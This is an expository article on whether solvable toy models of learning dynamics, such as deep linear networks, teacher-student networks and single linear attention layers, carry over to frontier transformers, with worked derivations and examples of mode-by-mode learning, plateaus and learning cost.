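# Whether solvable toy models of structure formation can be extrapolated to frontier transformers

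## What solvable models are and what counts as transfer

In neural network theory, a solvable model is a simplified learning system whose course of training or final error theorists can calculate, either exactly or in a stated limit such as infinite size. They build such models because nobody can do the same calculation for a frontier transformer, the kind of network behind current large language models. From a solvable model's equations, they can work out which patterns in the data the system learns, in what order and how fast. How much of this holds for frontier transformers is an open question, partly because "holds" can mean several different things.

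### Training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four ingredients: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The basic learning rule is gradient descent, which works out in which direction the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way:

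θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. As the steps shrink toward zero, the rule becomes a differential equation, and the smooth motion it describes is called gradient flow. A loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. Some loss curves fall smoothly, while others stay on a plateau for a long time and then drop.

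Most parameters are in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Any matrix can be split into independent channels, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called the singular value, and sends the result along one direction in the output. The matrix that turns (a, b) into (5a, 0.1b) has singular values 5 and 0.1, so for most purposes only the first channel matters. Before training, the weights are random and their singular values reflect nothing about the data. During training, a few singular values often grow much larger than the rest, along directions that match patterns in the data. This is the simplest case of structure formation, in which organised, usually low-dimensional patterns appear in a network's weights and internal activity during training.

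Researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient during training. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of understanding training to complexity rather than opacity, because the equations of motion are known but the interactions among millions or billions of parameters make them too complicated to solve.

### The transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. A layer has two parts, attention heads and a feed-forward network. The heads move information between positions. Each head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, passes the scores through a softmax (a function that turns them into positive weights summing to one), and takes the weighted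 average of what those positions hold. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Depth is the number of layers. The transformer outputs probabilities for the next token, and pretraining lowers the loss on that prediction over a very large body of text.

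For a sense of size, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 93 layers with 96 attention heads, according to the company. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion at a time. Moonshot AI pretrained an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which the model acted in real and synthetic environments and training strengthened the behaviour that earned reward.

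### Three solvable families

A model can be "solvable" in several senses. Sometimes there is a formula for every weight at every moment of training. Sometimes theorists cannot follow the individual weights but can follow a few summary quantities that obey their own equations. Sometimes the equations become exact only as some size goes to infinity. The data nearly always have to be simple as well as the network. Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, points out that a physicist's toy model has to explain data that nature supplies, whereas a machine-learning researcher can design the data too. Liu therefore treats a model as a network plus data, either of which can be simple or complex.

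Deep linear networks are the oldest of the three families considered here. They stack several weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between, so the stack can only compute what one matrix could. Training is still complicated, because the matrices multiply one another and the right change to one depends on the others. The best-known result about them is that, under suitable starting conditions, they learn the strongest pattern linking inputs to outputs first and the weaker ones later.

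In a teacher-student model, one network (the student) learns from labels that a second, fixed network (the teacher) produces. Because the theorist chose the teacher, they know exactly what there is to learn. The student usually has a single layer of nonlinear hidden units, and the summary quantities measure how closely each student unit aligns with each teacher unit.

The third family deals with in-context learning, in which a network performs a new task from examples in its input with no change to its weights. A single attention layer receives a list of paired numbers that follow a linear rule, then one more input, and must predict the matching output. The rule differs from list to list. Most versions use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax to keep the equations tractable. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the exact training dynamics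 of a single linear attention head trained on a finite number of examples, which makes it possible to follow memorisation and generalisation as they emerge.

Theorists also solve networks in the "lazy" regime, where internal features barely change during training. These networks form almost no new structure, so they fall outside the three families.

The table sets the standard members of each family against a frontier transformer.

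| | Frontier transformer | Deep linear network | Teacher-student model | One attention layer on linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Present, sometimes mixed with linear attention | No attention at all | No attention at all | Keeps attention, usually drops the softmax |
| Nonlinear feed-forward layers | Present | Drops them | Keeps one | Drops them |
| Depth | Tens of layers | Keeps depth, as a chain of matrices | One hidden layer | One layer |
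| Optimiser | Muon or Adam variants, in finite noisy steps | Gradient flow | Plain gradient descent, one fresh example per step | Gradient flow or plain gradient descent |
| Data | Text, code, images | Only correlations matter; inputs often uncorrelated with one another | Random inputs, teacher's labels | Random inputs, a new linear rule for each list |
| Scale | Up to trillions of parameters and tokens | Exact at any width in special cases | Exact as the input dimension goes to infinity | Exact at finite size or in a limit, depending on the version |
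| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Present | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

Leaving the softmax out of a solvable model looks less drastic than it did a few years ago, because 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use what codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes as a variant of linear attention. But roughly every fourth layer uses full attention, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* shows, and a solution for a single linear layer does not cover a deep stack that alternates between the two kinds.

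The gap in the optimiser row, however, is wider than it seems. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large language model, describes three departures from plain gradient descent. The developers train with Muon, an optimiser that reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that its singular values are roughly equal. They use a different optimiser, AdamW, for the embeddings, the output projection and the vector-shaped parameters. They also clip the weights that produce attention scores, because the scores grew under Muon.

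No single family of solvable models covers all of the behaviour. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, concede that each nonlinear toy model so far captures only part of it and that there is no unified framework yet. They list applying solvable models to reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### Four levels of transfer

A toy-model result transfers if it also holds in a realistic network, and there are four levels of transfer. Transfer of the phenomenon, the weakest level, means that both systems show the same behaviour, such as a plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop. Transfer of the mechanism means that the behaviour has the same cause in both. Transfer of the numbers means that the toy equations give the right quantities for the realistic network, such as the length of the plateau. Transfer of an intervention means that the equations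 correctly predict the effect of changing the training, for instance by removing part of the data or shrinking the initial weights.

A model can predict a phenomenon correctly but have the wrong mechanism. For example, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. Newton derived this in 1687 from a fluid of stationary particles that repel one another with a force inversely proportional to their distance. But the particles of a real gas move, and the pressure comes from their impacts on the walls. Kinetic theory, which later physicists developed, has the right mechanism. In its simplest form, with molecules that take up no room and exert no forces at a distance, it gives the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T temperature.

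A model can have the right mechanism and still predict the wrong numbers. The ideal gas law puts the ratio PV/nRT at exactly 1. For air at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the measured ratio is 0.9999 at 1 bar (ordinary atmospheric pressure) but 1.32 at 500 bar. At 500 bar the molecules still produce pressure by hitting the walls, but they are so crowded that their own volume matters.

Accurate numbers also don't guarantee a correct prediction about an intervention. At 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives the pressure of air to within 4 per cent from 1 to 200 bar. But nitrogen, which makes up about four fifths of air, cools from 300 kelvin to about 270 when it is forced through a porous plug that lowers its pressure from 200 bar to 1. An ideal gas would stay at 300 kelvin, because its energy depends only on its temperature. Hydrogen that starts at room temperature warms up instead. Both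 changes come from forces between molecules, which the ideal gas law omits, and a model without those forces cannot predict even whether a gas will warm or cool.

The corresponding tests for networks take different amounts of work. Anyone can check the phenomenon by looking at a loss curve, but a match is weak evidence because many different processes could produce a plateau and a drop. Checking the mechanism requires measuring whether the quantity that grows in the toy model also grows in the network's weights. To test the numbers, researchers should record the prediction before the run and leave no free constants to fit afterwards. Testing an intervention requires a second training run with one thing changed.

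The levels also do not always build on one another. Newton's model of stationary particles gave a correct law for the wrong reason, and machine learning has a milder case. Engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one, following scaling rules that theorists derived for infinitely wide networks. This works well, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why it works at the widths people use.

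### Why a toy result might carry over

There are two standard reasons for expecting transfer, and they call for different evidence.

One reason a toy result might transfer is that the toy model and the large network share the cause of the behaviour. Both learn by gradient descent, and both contain weight matrices that multiply one another. If that multiplication makes strong patterns appear before weak ones, the same ordering should appear in a transformer, unless something else in the transformer overrides it. The usual complaint, in Liu's words, is that a toy result may hold in a real model "for entirely different reasons". Liu's remedy is to move from the toy model to the real one by changing one feature at a time, watching for the point at which the behaviour changes. In one project Liu describes, a large image-generating network showed a curious effect on ordinary photographs. A student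 reproduced the effect with a tiny network on two-dimensional data, but the quantity that tracked it there did not track it in the large network, so nobody could tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu proposed keeping the large network and cutting its training data to ten images, one per category, to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the data. Good evidence for a shared cause would be to measure the proposed cause inside the large network and show that weakening it weakens the behaviour.

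The other reason is universality, the idea that the behaviour does not depend on the omitted details at all. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models explain systems they barely resemble, because there is an account of why the differences are irrelevant. Their main example is a crude simulation in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid. Real fluids don't move this way, but the particles' averaged motion reproduces the flow of a liquid through a pipe. The renormalization group is a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces small patches of a system with their averages. Systems that reach the same end point under this procedure behave alike at large scales, and the features they share are locality, conservation and symmetry.

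Philosophers dispute how separate the two reasons are. Marc Lange objected in 2015 that belonging to the same universality class is itself a shared feature, so the second reason reduces to the first. A defence of Batterman and Rice, *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers Lange's wider case by arguing that the thing to explain is a pattern across many systems. It adds that without a demonstration that the details are irrelevant, the match between the grid and the fluid might be a coincidence, and no one would know how far to trust it. On the other side, *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the renormalization group cannot provide the whole demonstration by itself.

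If a neural network's behaviour is universal across optimisers, swapping the optimiser, a detail the toy model leaves out, should change nothing important, whereas behaviour that comes from a shared cause may well change, because the optimiser acts directly on the weights. Researchers can therefore support a claim of universality by varying the omitted details widely and finding the same result, ideally with a derivation of why. Their tests should also show where the class ends, as they do for gases. When pressure and temperature are measured relative to each gas's critical point, substances as different as methane, nitrogen and carbon dioxide fall close to a single curve, while hydrogen, helium and neon do not.

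Nobody has a comparable derivation for deep networks, only observations, which Simon and colleagues collect. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the models improve, although the degree of likeness depends heavily on the similarity measure. These comparisons are mostly between large networks trained on natural data, so they are weak evidence about whether a toy model belongs to the same class. Representations may also converge for different reasons in toy models than in other networks. In deep linear networks, they provably converge because of a bias in noisy gradient descent, but recent evidence suggests that in more varied settings the convergence comes from structure in the data.

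## Deep linear networks: learning one direction at a time

The claim that deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones comes from a short calculation by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. For a network with two weight matrices, they solved for the strength of each pattern at every moment of training.

### From two matrices to one equation

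The network multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W₁ and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. Training lowers the squared error, which is the squared difference between outputs and targets, added up over the examples. Under gradient flow the weights obey

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

Here τ is a time constant (one over the learning rate) and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The data affects training only through two matrices. Σxx measures how strongly each pair of input components varies together across the training set, and Σyx measures the same for each pairing of an output component with an input component.

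Saxe and colleagues then assume whitened inputs, whose components all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Σxx becomes the identity matrix and drops out of the equations, so only Σyx describes the task. Each independent channel of Σyx is a mode of the task, and its singular value, s, is the mode's strength.

The modes still interfere with one another during training. Weights that serve the same mode strengthen each other, but weights that serve different modes compete for the hidden units, and this competition makes the general equations hard to solve. Saxe and colleagues avoid it by choosing a task-aligned start, in which W₁ already reads from the modes' input directions, W₂ already writes to their output directions, and each mode has a hidden direction to itself. From such a start the modes never interact. Two numbers describe each one: p, the strength of its path through W₁, and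 q, the strength of its path through W₂. They obey

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

Multiplying the equation for p by p and the equation for q by q gives the same right-hand side, so p² − q² never changes. If the layers start out equal, or "balanced", they stay equal. The mode's overall strength in the network is a = pq. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a), and when p = q this becomes

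τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a is there because each layer's gradient passes through the other layer: while W₂ is close to zero, changing W₁ hardly affects the output. A mode that starts near zero therefore grows slowly however large its error is. It grows exponentially at first, at a rate of 2s/τ, and levels off as it approaches s. The full solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

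a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a(0))

The mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/a(0) − 1). Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to s.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has three modes, with s = 4, 1 and 0.25. Each starts at a(0) = 0.001, and τ = 1. The formula gives these strengths:

| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Mode with s = 0.25 |
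|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The half-learning times are about 1.04, 3.45 and 11.0. The remaining error, the sum of (s − a)² over the modes, starts at about 17. It falls to about 1.06 once the network has learned the strongest mode and to about 0.06 once it has learned the next. Between the drops, the weights pass near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

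A smaller starting value separates the stages further. With a(0) = 0.000001, the half-learning times become 1.90, 6.91 and 24.9. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength takes as long as before (0.55, 2.2 and 8.8), so a larger share of the run passes before the climbs start.

None of this happens with a single weight matrix. There the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and all three modes reach half strength at t = 0.69. One matrix can compute everything that two can, so the ordering comes entirely from the way the layers multiply. With L balanced matrices in a chain, the equation is

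τ da/dt = L·a^(2 − 2/L)·(s − a)

which reduces to the one-layer and two-layer cases when L is 1 or 2. From three matrices upwards, the wait before a mode takes off grows as a power of 1/a(0) instead of its logarithm.

"Simple" here means low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) proved in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* that, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero, the network computes the best rank-k solution to the task after its k-th transition. They proved the same order for ordinary gradient descent, provided the steps are small compared with the gaps between the modes' strengths.

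### Large starting weights

The solution looks quite different when the layers start out far from equal. The quantity p² − q² keeps its starting value, λ, and the growth equation becomes

τ da/dt = √(4a² + λ²)·(s − a)

If λ is much larger than the strengths the network has to learn, the square root hardly changes during training, so every mode approaches its target exponentially and at the same rate. With λ = 10 in the worked example, all three modes reach half strength between t = 0.067 and t = 0.069. The network learns much faster, but it no longer learns the modes one after another. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact solutions for the whole range from small λ to large. When λ is large, the network is in the lazy regime, where the layer with large weights stays close to a fixed matrix that carries no information about the task.

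Engineers usually draw all the weights at random rather than deliberately starting one layer large and the other small. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (Tu, Aranguri and Jacot, 2024) analyses that case for a network with w hidden units and random starting weights of variance σ². Along an aligned mode, its formula gives a growth rate of about 2√(a² + σ⁴w²)·(s − a), which is the equation above with σ²w in place of λ/2. Modes weaker than σ²w all grow at roughly the same pace, and a mode speeds up once it passes that threshold. In one experiment the target had rank five, and its five singular values accelerated as they crossed the threshold and converged before the rest. If the threshold is higher than every mode in the task, the whole run is lazy. A network can also be lazy in its weak modes and rich in its strong ones at the same time, so it may not be in a single regime.

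### Broad categories before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before finer ones, such as bird versus fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the two-layer solution to explain why. The network takes an item as input and has to produce the item's properties.

A small version of the task shows the mechanism. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. In addition, the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. If each item has its own input unit, the correlation matrix has four modes:

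- what all four items have in common, with strength √7, or about 2.65
- animal versus plant, with strength √3, or about 1.73
- canary versus salmon, with strength 1
- oak versus rose, with strength 1

The animal–plant mode is stronger because it accounts for variation across all four items and several properties, while the canary–salmon mode involves only two items. Starting again from 0.001, the network half-learns the animal–plant distinction at t = 2.15 and both finer distinctions at t = 3.45.

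The same numbers explain a kind of error also seen in children, who sometimes hold false beliefs that nothing in their experience taught them, such as that worms have bones. In the network, the prediction that a salmon can fly is a sum over modes. When fully learned, the shared mode contributes +0.25, the animal–plant mode +0.25 and the canary–salmon mode −0.5, so the prediction is correctly zero. But the network learns the positive contributions first, so the prediction climbs to about 0.38 near t = 2.6 before falling back. In a single-layer network, all the contributions grow in step and cancel throughout, so the error never appears.

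For a more general case, Saxe and colleagues generated items by passing properties down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation on each branch. They calculated that broader splits always had larger singular values. This order comes from the data, and other data can reverse it. If the similarity between members of different subgroups is negative, the finer distinction can be the stronger one, and the network then learns it first. Saxe and colleagues use this to account for experiments in which people learn middle-level categories such as "bird" before "animal". The theory therefore predicts that the network learns stronger distinctions before weaker ones. It predicts that broad distinctions come before fine ones only when the broad ones are stronger, which has to be checked for each dataset.

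The size of the starting weights matters here too. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same items and compared the patterns of similarity among the items' hidden activities. Two networks that started from small random weights ended with nearly identical patterns, while two that started from large random weights had different patterns even though they computed the same outputs.

### Signal, noise and early stopping

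If real structure produces strong modes and noise produces weak ones, stopping training early should keep the structure and leave out the noise. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, worked this out mathematically for a linear student network trained on labels from a low-rank linear teacher, corrupted by random noise.

Consider 100 inputs, 50 outputs and noise of strength 1. The noise alone gives the training data singular values from about 0.29 to 1.71. It also slightly inflates a teacher mode of strength 3, to 3.25, which is still clear of the noise range. Starting from 0.001, the student half-learns this mode at t = 1.24 and the strongest noise mode at t = 2.18. Error on new examples is lowest somewhere between these times and rises as the student starts to fit noise. The calculation also explains why networks fit randomly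 labelled data more slowly than real data. Random labels spread the same total variation over many weak modes, which take longer to learn.

Early stopping has two limits even in this favorable setting. No stopping time can recover a teacher mode weaker than 0.84, because such a mode leaves no trace in the directions of the data's singular vectors. And when teacher modes differ in strength, the student overshoots the strong ones, because of the inflation, before it learns the weak ones. Lampinen and Ganguli give a procedure that does at least as well as gradient descent with the best stopping time. It computes the singular values of the training data directly, sets those that don't stand above the noise to zero, and shrinks the rest by the right amount.

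The separation also depends on small initial weights. Tu and colleagues show that a lazy network fits signal and noise at the same rate, so its test error never approaches zero. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, likewise conclude that large initial weights harm generalisation when data are limited.

A strong mode accounts for a lot of the variation in the training set, but it may reflect an accidental regularity rather than a real one. Simon and colleagues describe the benefit of this learning order only as a hypothesis for deep learning in general.

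### Which assumptions the conclusions need

Without whitening, a formula for the learning dynamics still exists if the input correlations and the input–output correlations share the same directions. Gidel and colleagues show that the order in which the network learns the modes then depends on the singular values of Σyx, while each mode's final strength is its singular value divided by the input variance along that direction. Changing the units of an input can therefore change the order. Suppose one input direction has variance 10 and a true coefficient of 0.5, and another has variance 0.1 and a true coefficient of 5. Their singular values are 5 and 0.5, so the network learns the smaller coefficient first, in about a tenth of the time.

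If the two sets of correlations don't share directions, the modes interact and the exact formula fails. Gidel and colleagues measured how far three image datasets depart from each assumption, on a scale from 0 (the assumption holds) to 1. The departure from whitening was 0.70 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.68 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 0.70 for a reduced version of ImageNet (a larger photograph collection). The departure from shared directions was 0.028, 0.030 and 0.17, so this weaker assumption is clearly more realistic. But their bound on the error from assuming shared directions grows faster than exponentially with training time, so it guarantees little for a long run.

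The exact curve assumes that the initial weights are already aligned with the task's directions, which isn't true in practice, but small random weights become aligned during training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that near zero, the weights along each mode grow exponentially at a rate set by the mode's strength s, so the strongest mode soon dominates. If the weights start at size ε, then when those along the strongest mode reach order 1, those along the second strongest have size of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. With ε = 0.001 and strengths of 4 and 1, that is about 0.006. With strengths of 4 and 3.9, it is about 0.84, so the network learns the two modes practically together. The order of learning is therefore reliable only when the strengths are well separated.

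In simulations, assuming alignment causes larger errors in the predicted timing of learning than in the predicted outcome. Lampinen and Ganguli found that randomly initialized student networks learned more slowly than the formula predicts, much more so with three hidden layers than with one, but reached almost the same lowest test error. An exception occurs if the layers are exactly balanced but a mode starts with the wrong sign, because its strength then rises slowly to zero and stays there. Tu and colleagues point out that with random signs such a network would miss about half the modes. Ordinary random initialization avoids this because the layers are never exactly balanced.

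**Squared loss.** The term (s − a), with its fixed target s, comes from the squared error. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the correct token a low probability. Its gradient depends on all the outputs, so the modes affect one another even from an aligned start. When the network can classify every training example correctly, there is also no finite target, because the loss can keep falling as the weights grow. The sigmoid and its half-learning times therefore no longer hold. Part of the ordering should still hold at the very start of training, while the outputs are close to zero. The gradient of any smooth loss is then nearly constant, and the weights grow fastest along its strongest direction. Tu and colleagues' formula for the effect of the starting weights also holds for general smooth losses.

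A linear network responds only to correlations between single inputs and outputs. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Neither input correlates with the target, so Σyx is zero and a linear network learns nothing, although a small nonlinear network can solve the task. Language often requires both computations that depend on context and keeping track of who did what in an event, which Saxe and colleagues list among the abilities that need nonlinear processing.

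Nonlinearity also changes how the starting weights affect learning. Kunin and colleagues (2024) found in *Get rich quick* that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced starting weights. In nonlinear networks, unbalanced starting weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning, so the rule that unequal layers make learning lazy does not carry over from linear networks.

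### What nonlinear networks do

Saxe and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their 2013 paper. They trained a linear network and one with tanh units (which squash large values) on the same 32 inputs, with 1,000 output features generated from a tree. Both networks started from small random weights. They learned the seven modes that were tracked in the predicted order, along curves close to the formula, though with some delay. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent". One reason for caution is that tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights is nearly linear at the start of training. The formula should become less accurate as the weights grow.

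Lampinen and Ganguli used a different nonlinearity, the leaky ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. As in the linear case, error in networks with one or three hidden layers fell in stages, sometimes levelled off, and then rose on the test set as the networks overfitted, but the nonlinear networks started overfitting earlier. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise can become coupled to a strong mode the network has already learned, which is impossible in a linear network because the modes stay separate.

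Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, dropped several of the linear theory's assumptions at once. They trained a convolutional network with cross-entropy and noisy gradient descent on MNIST digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. The network relied only on the digit's shape for a long time before also using the pixel (under Muon, it learned both together). On images where digit and pixel disagreed, its accuracy over time roughly followed the curve predicted by a two-mode linear theory. When they made the pixel brighter, gradient descent lost its advantage over Muon on images without the pixel, as expected if the network learns a strong enough shortcut first. This is some evidence that the theory can predict the effects of interventions, but only their direction, because they assumed the strengths of the two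 features instead of computing them from the images.

In many other experiments, several of which Simon and colleagues cite, nonlinear networks also learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Simon and colleagues list small initial weights, greater depth, noisier gradients and an explicit penalty on large weights as factors that strengthen this bias. Definitions of "simple" vary, however. Zhang and colleagues, who extend the saddle-to-saddle account to other architectures, call a function simple if it needs few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads. For a linear network, one singular value decomposition of the data gives every mode and its strength before training starts. Nobody has a general way to do this for a nonlinear network, so it is much easier to recognise the strong-first order after a run than to predict what the network will learn first.

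## Two-layer teacher-student models: plateaus and specialised hidden units

A deep linear network cannot learn a target such as the product of two inputs. Teacher-student models have nonlinear hidden units, so they can represent such targets, and theorists can still solve the models if they choose both the teacher and the input distribution.

### From many weights to a few overlaps

The method of solution dates from 1995. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla apply it to a student network with N inputs and K hidden units. Hidden unit i has weight vector Jᵢ and activation xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ on input ξ. The student's output is the sum of g(xᵢ) over its hidden units, where g is an S-shaped function. The teacher has the same form, with M hidden units, fixed weight vectors Bₙ and activations yₙ. All hidden-to-output weights are fixed at 1. At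 each step, the student receives a fresh random input and takes one gradient step on the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.

Three sets of overlaps summarise the two networks:

- Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ, between two student units
- Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ, between a student unit and a teacher unit
- Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ, between two teacher units, which never changes

These are enough because of the way the inputs enter. The input components have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Each activation adds up many small contributions from them, so for large N the activations jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The covariances of that distribution are exactly Q, R and T. The student's error depends on the input only through the activations, and so does the change in Q and R at each step. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, work out the averages explicitly. The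 equations are

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

Here α is the number of examples divided by N, η is the learning rate, and δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope of g at xᵢ. Angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The equations are closed, meaning that their right-hand sides depend only on the overlaps. With three hidden units in each network and a million input units, the student has three million weights, but 15 changing numbers (six in Q and nine in R) describe its progress.

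### The plateau and how it ends

Saad and Solla's main example has three student units and three teacher units, with teacher vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Early in training, all three student vectors turn towards the direction of the sum of the teacher vectors. Each student unit then overlaps equally with every teacher unit (R is about 0.26), and the error settles near 0.02. This is about 96 per cent lower than the error of 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero, although no student unit matches any particular teacher unit.

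Training now stalls because the student units are alike and receive similar gradients, so gradient descent barely separates them. But this symmetric state is a saddle point, and any small difference from the random start grows exponentially. At a learning rate of 0.1, Saad and Solla's formula implies that the difference grows tenfold for about every 500N examples. They started the overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹², which makes the plateau very long. With an ordinary random start, the overlaps are around 1/√N and the plateau is much shorter. For large networks, the time constant of the escape is also proportional to K, so more hidden units mean a longer plateau.

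Eventually each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises towards 1 and its overlaps with the others fall to zero. This is called specialisation, and the error falls to zero with it if the learning rate is below a certain limit. The random initialisation determines which student unit matches which teacher unit.

The plateau looks like the ones in deep linear networks but has a different cause. A deep linear network plateaus because its weights along the next mode are tiny. In the teacher-student model, the plateau occurs because the hidden units are too similar, even though their weights are of ordinary size. Telling the two causes apart in a large network requires measuring its weights.

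### Students larger than their teacher

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that over any fixed training period (measured in α), the gap between the real overlaps and the overlaps the equations predict shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They then gave the student more hidden units than the teacher and added noise of variance σ² to the teacher's labels.

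If only the first layer learns and the learning rate is small, the final error of a student with S-shaped units is approximately

(ησ²/2π)·(K − M + M/√3)

Each of the K − M surplus student units has no teacher unit left to match, so it picks up noise and adds to the error. With four teacher units, increasing the number of student units from four to eight multiplies the error by about 2.7.

The result reverses when training also updates the output weights. In one run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units matched one teacher unit and three matched the other, and the output weights within each group added up to roughly the teacher's value. The student was averaging several noisy estimates of each teacher unit, so larger students had lower error. With linear or ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones), the error stayed constant as student size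 increased. When Goldt and colleagues shrank the training set enough, students larger than the teacher did best even when training updated only the first layer.

The effect of network size on error changed direction because of choices that a modeller might easily treat as details, so such results may not be universal. The equations also assume a fixed number of hidden units while the number of inputs goes to infinity, whereas transformer layers are wide. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) extends the overlap approach to hidden layers that grow with the input, but it keeps the output weights fixed, and training them reversed Goldt and colleagues' result.

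### How the target sets the cost of learning

The overlap equations describe training on one given teacher. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, asked which targets are hard to learn. They considered targets that depend on only a few of d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of inputs. These products can be added one at a time, counting how many new inputs each one brings in. The target's "leap" is the largest of these counts, under the ordering that makes the largest count as small as possible.

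Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps of gradient descent with a fresh example at each step. Each step costs about d operations per hidden unit, so the total time scales as d^max(leap, 2). With d = 1000, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
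| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Both targets use the same three inputs, but the longer one needs a thousand times less training. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input or pair of inputs correlates with it. The hidden units have to align with all three inputs at once, and at a random start the signal toward that alignment is about 1/d in size. In the longer target, x₁ correlates with the output directly, so the network learns it quickly. Once some hidden units respond to x₁, the x₁x₂ term gives a direct signal about x₂, and the x₁x₂x₃ term then does the same for x₃.

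A very wide network in the lazy regime behaves as a kernel method, which combines fixed features, so it gains nothing from these stepping stones. It would need at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either target, which is a billion here.

The conjecture predicts that adding simpler terms to a target should make its hardest term much easier to learn. Strength in the linear sense cannot explain this, because the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is the same with or without the simpler terms. How easily the network learns the term depends instead on how much of it the network has already learned.

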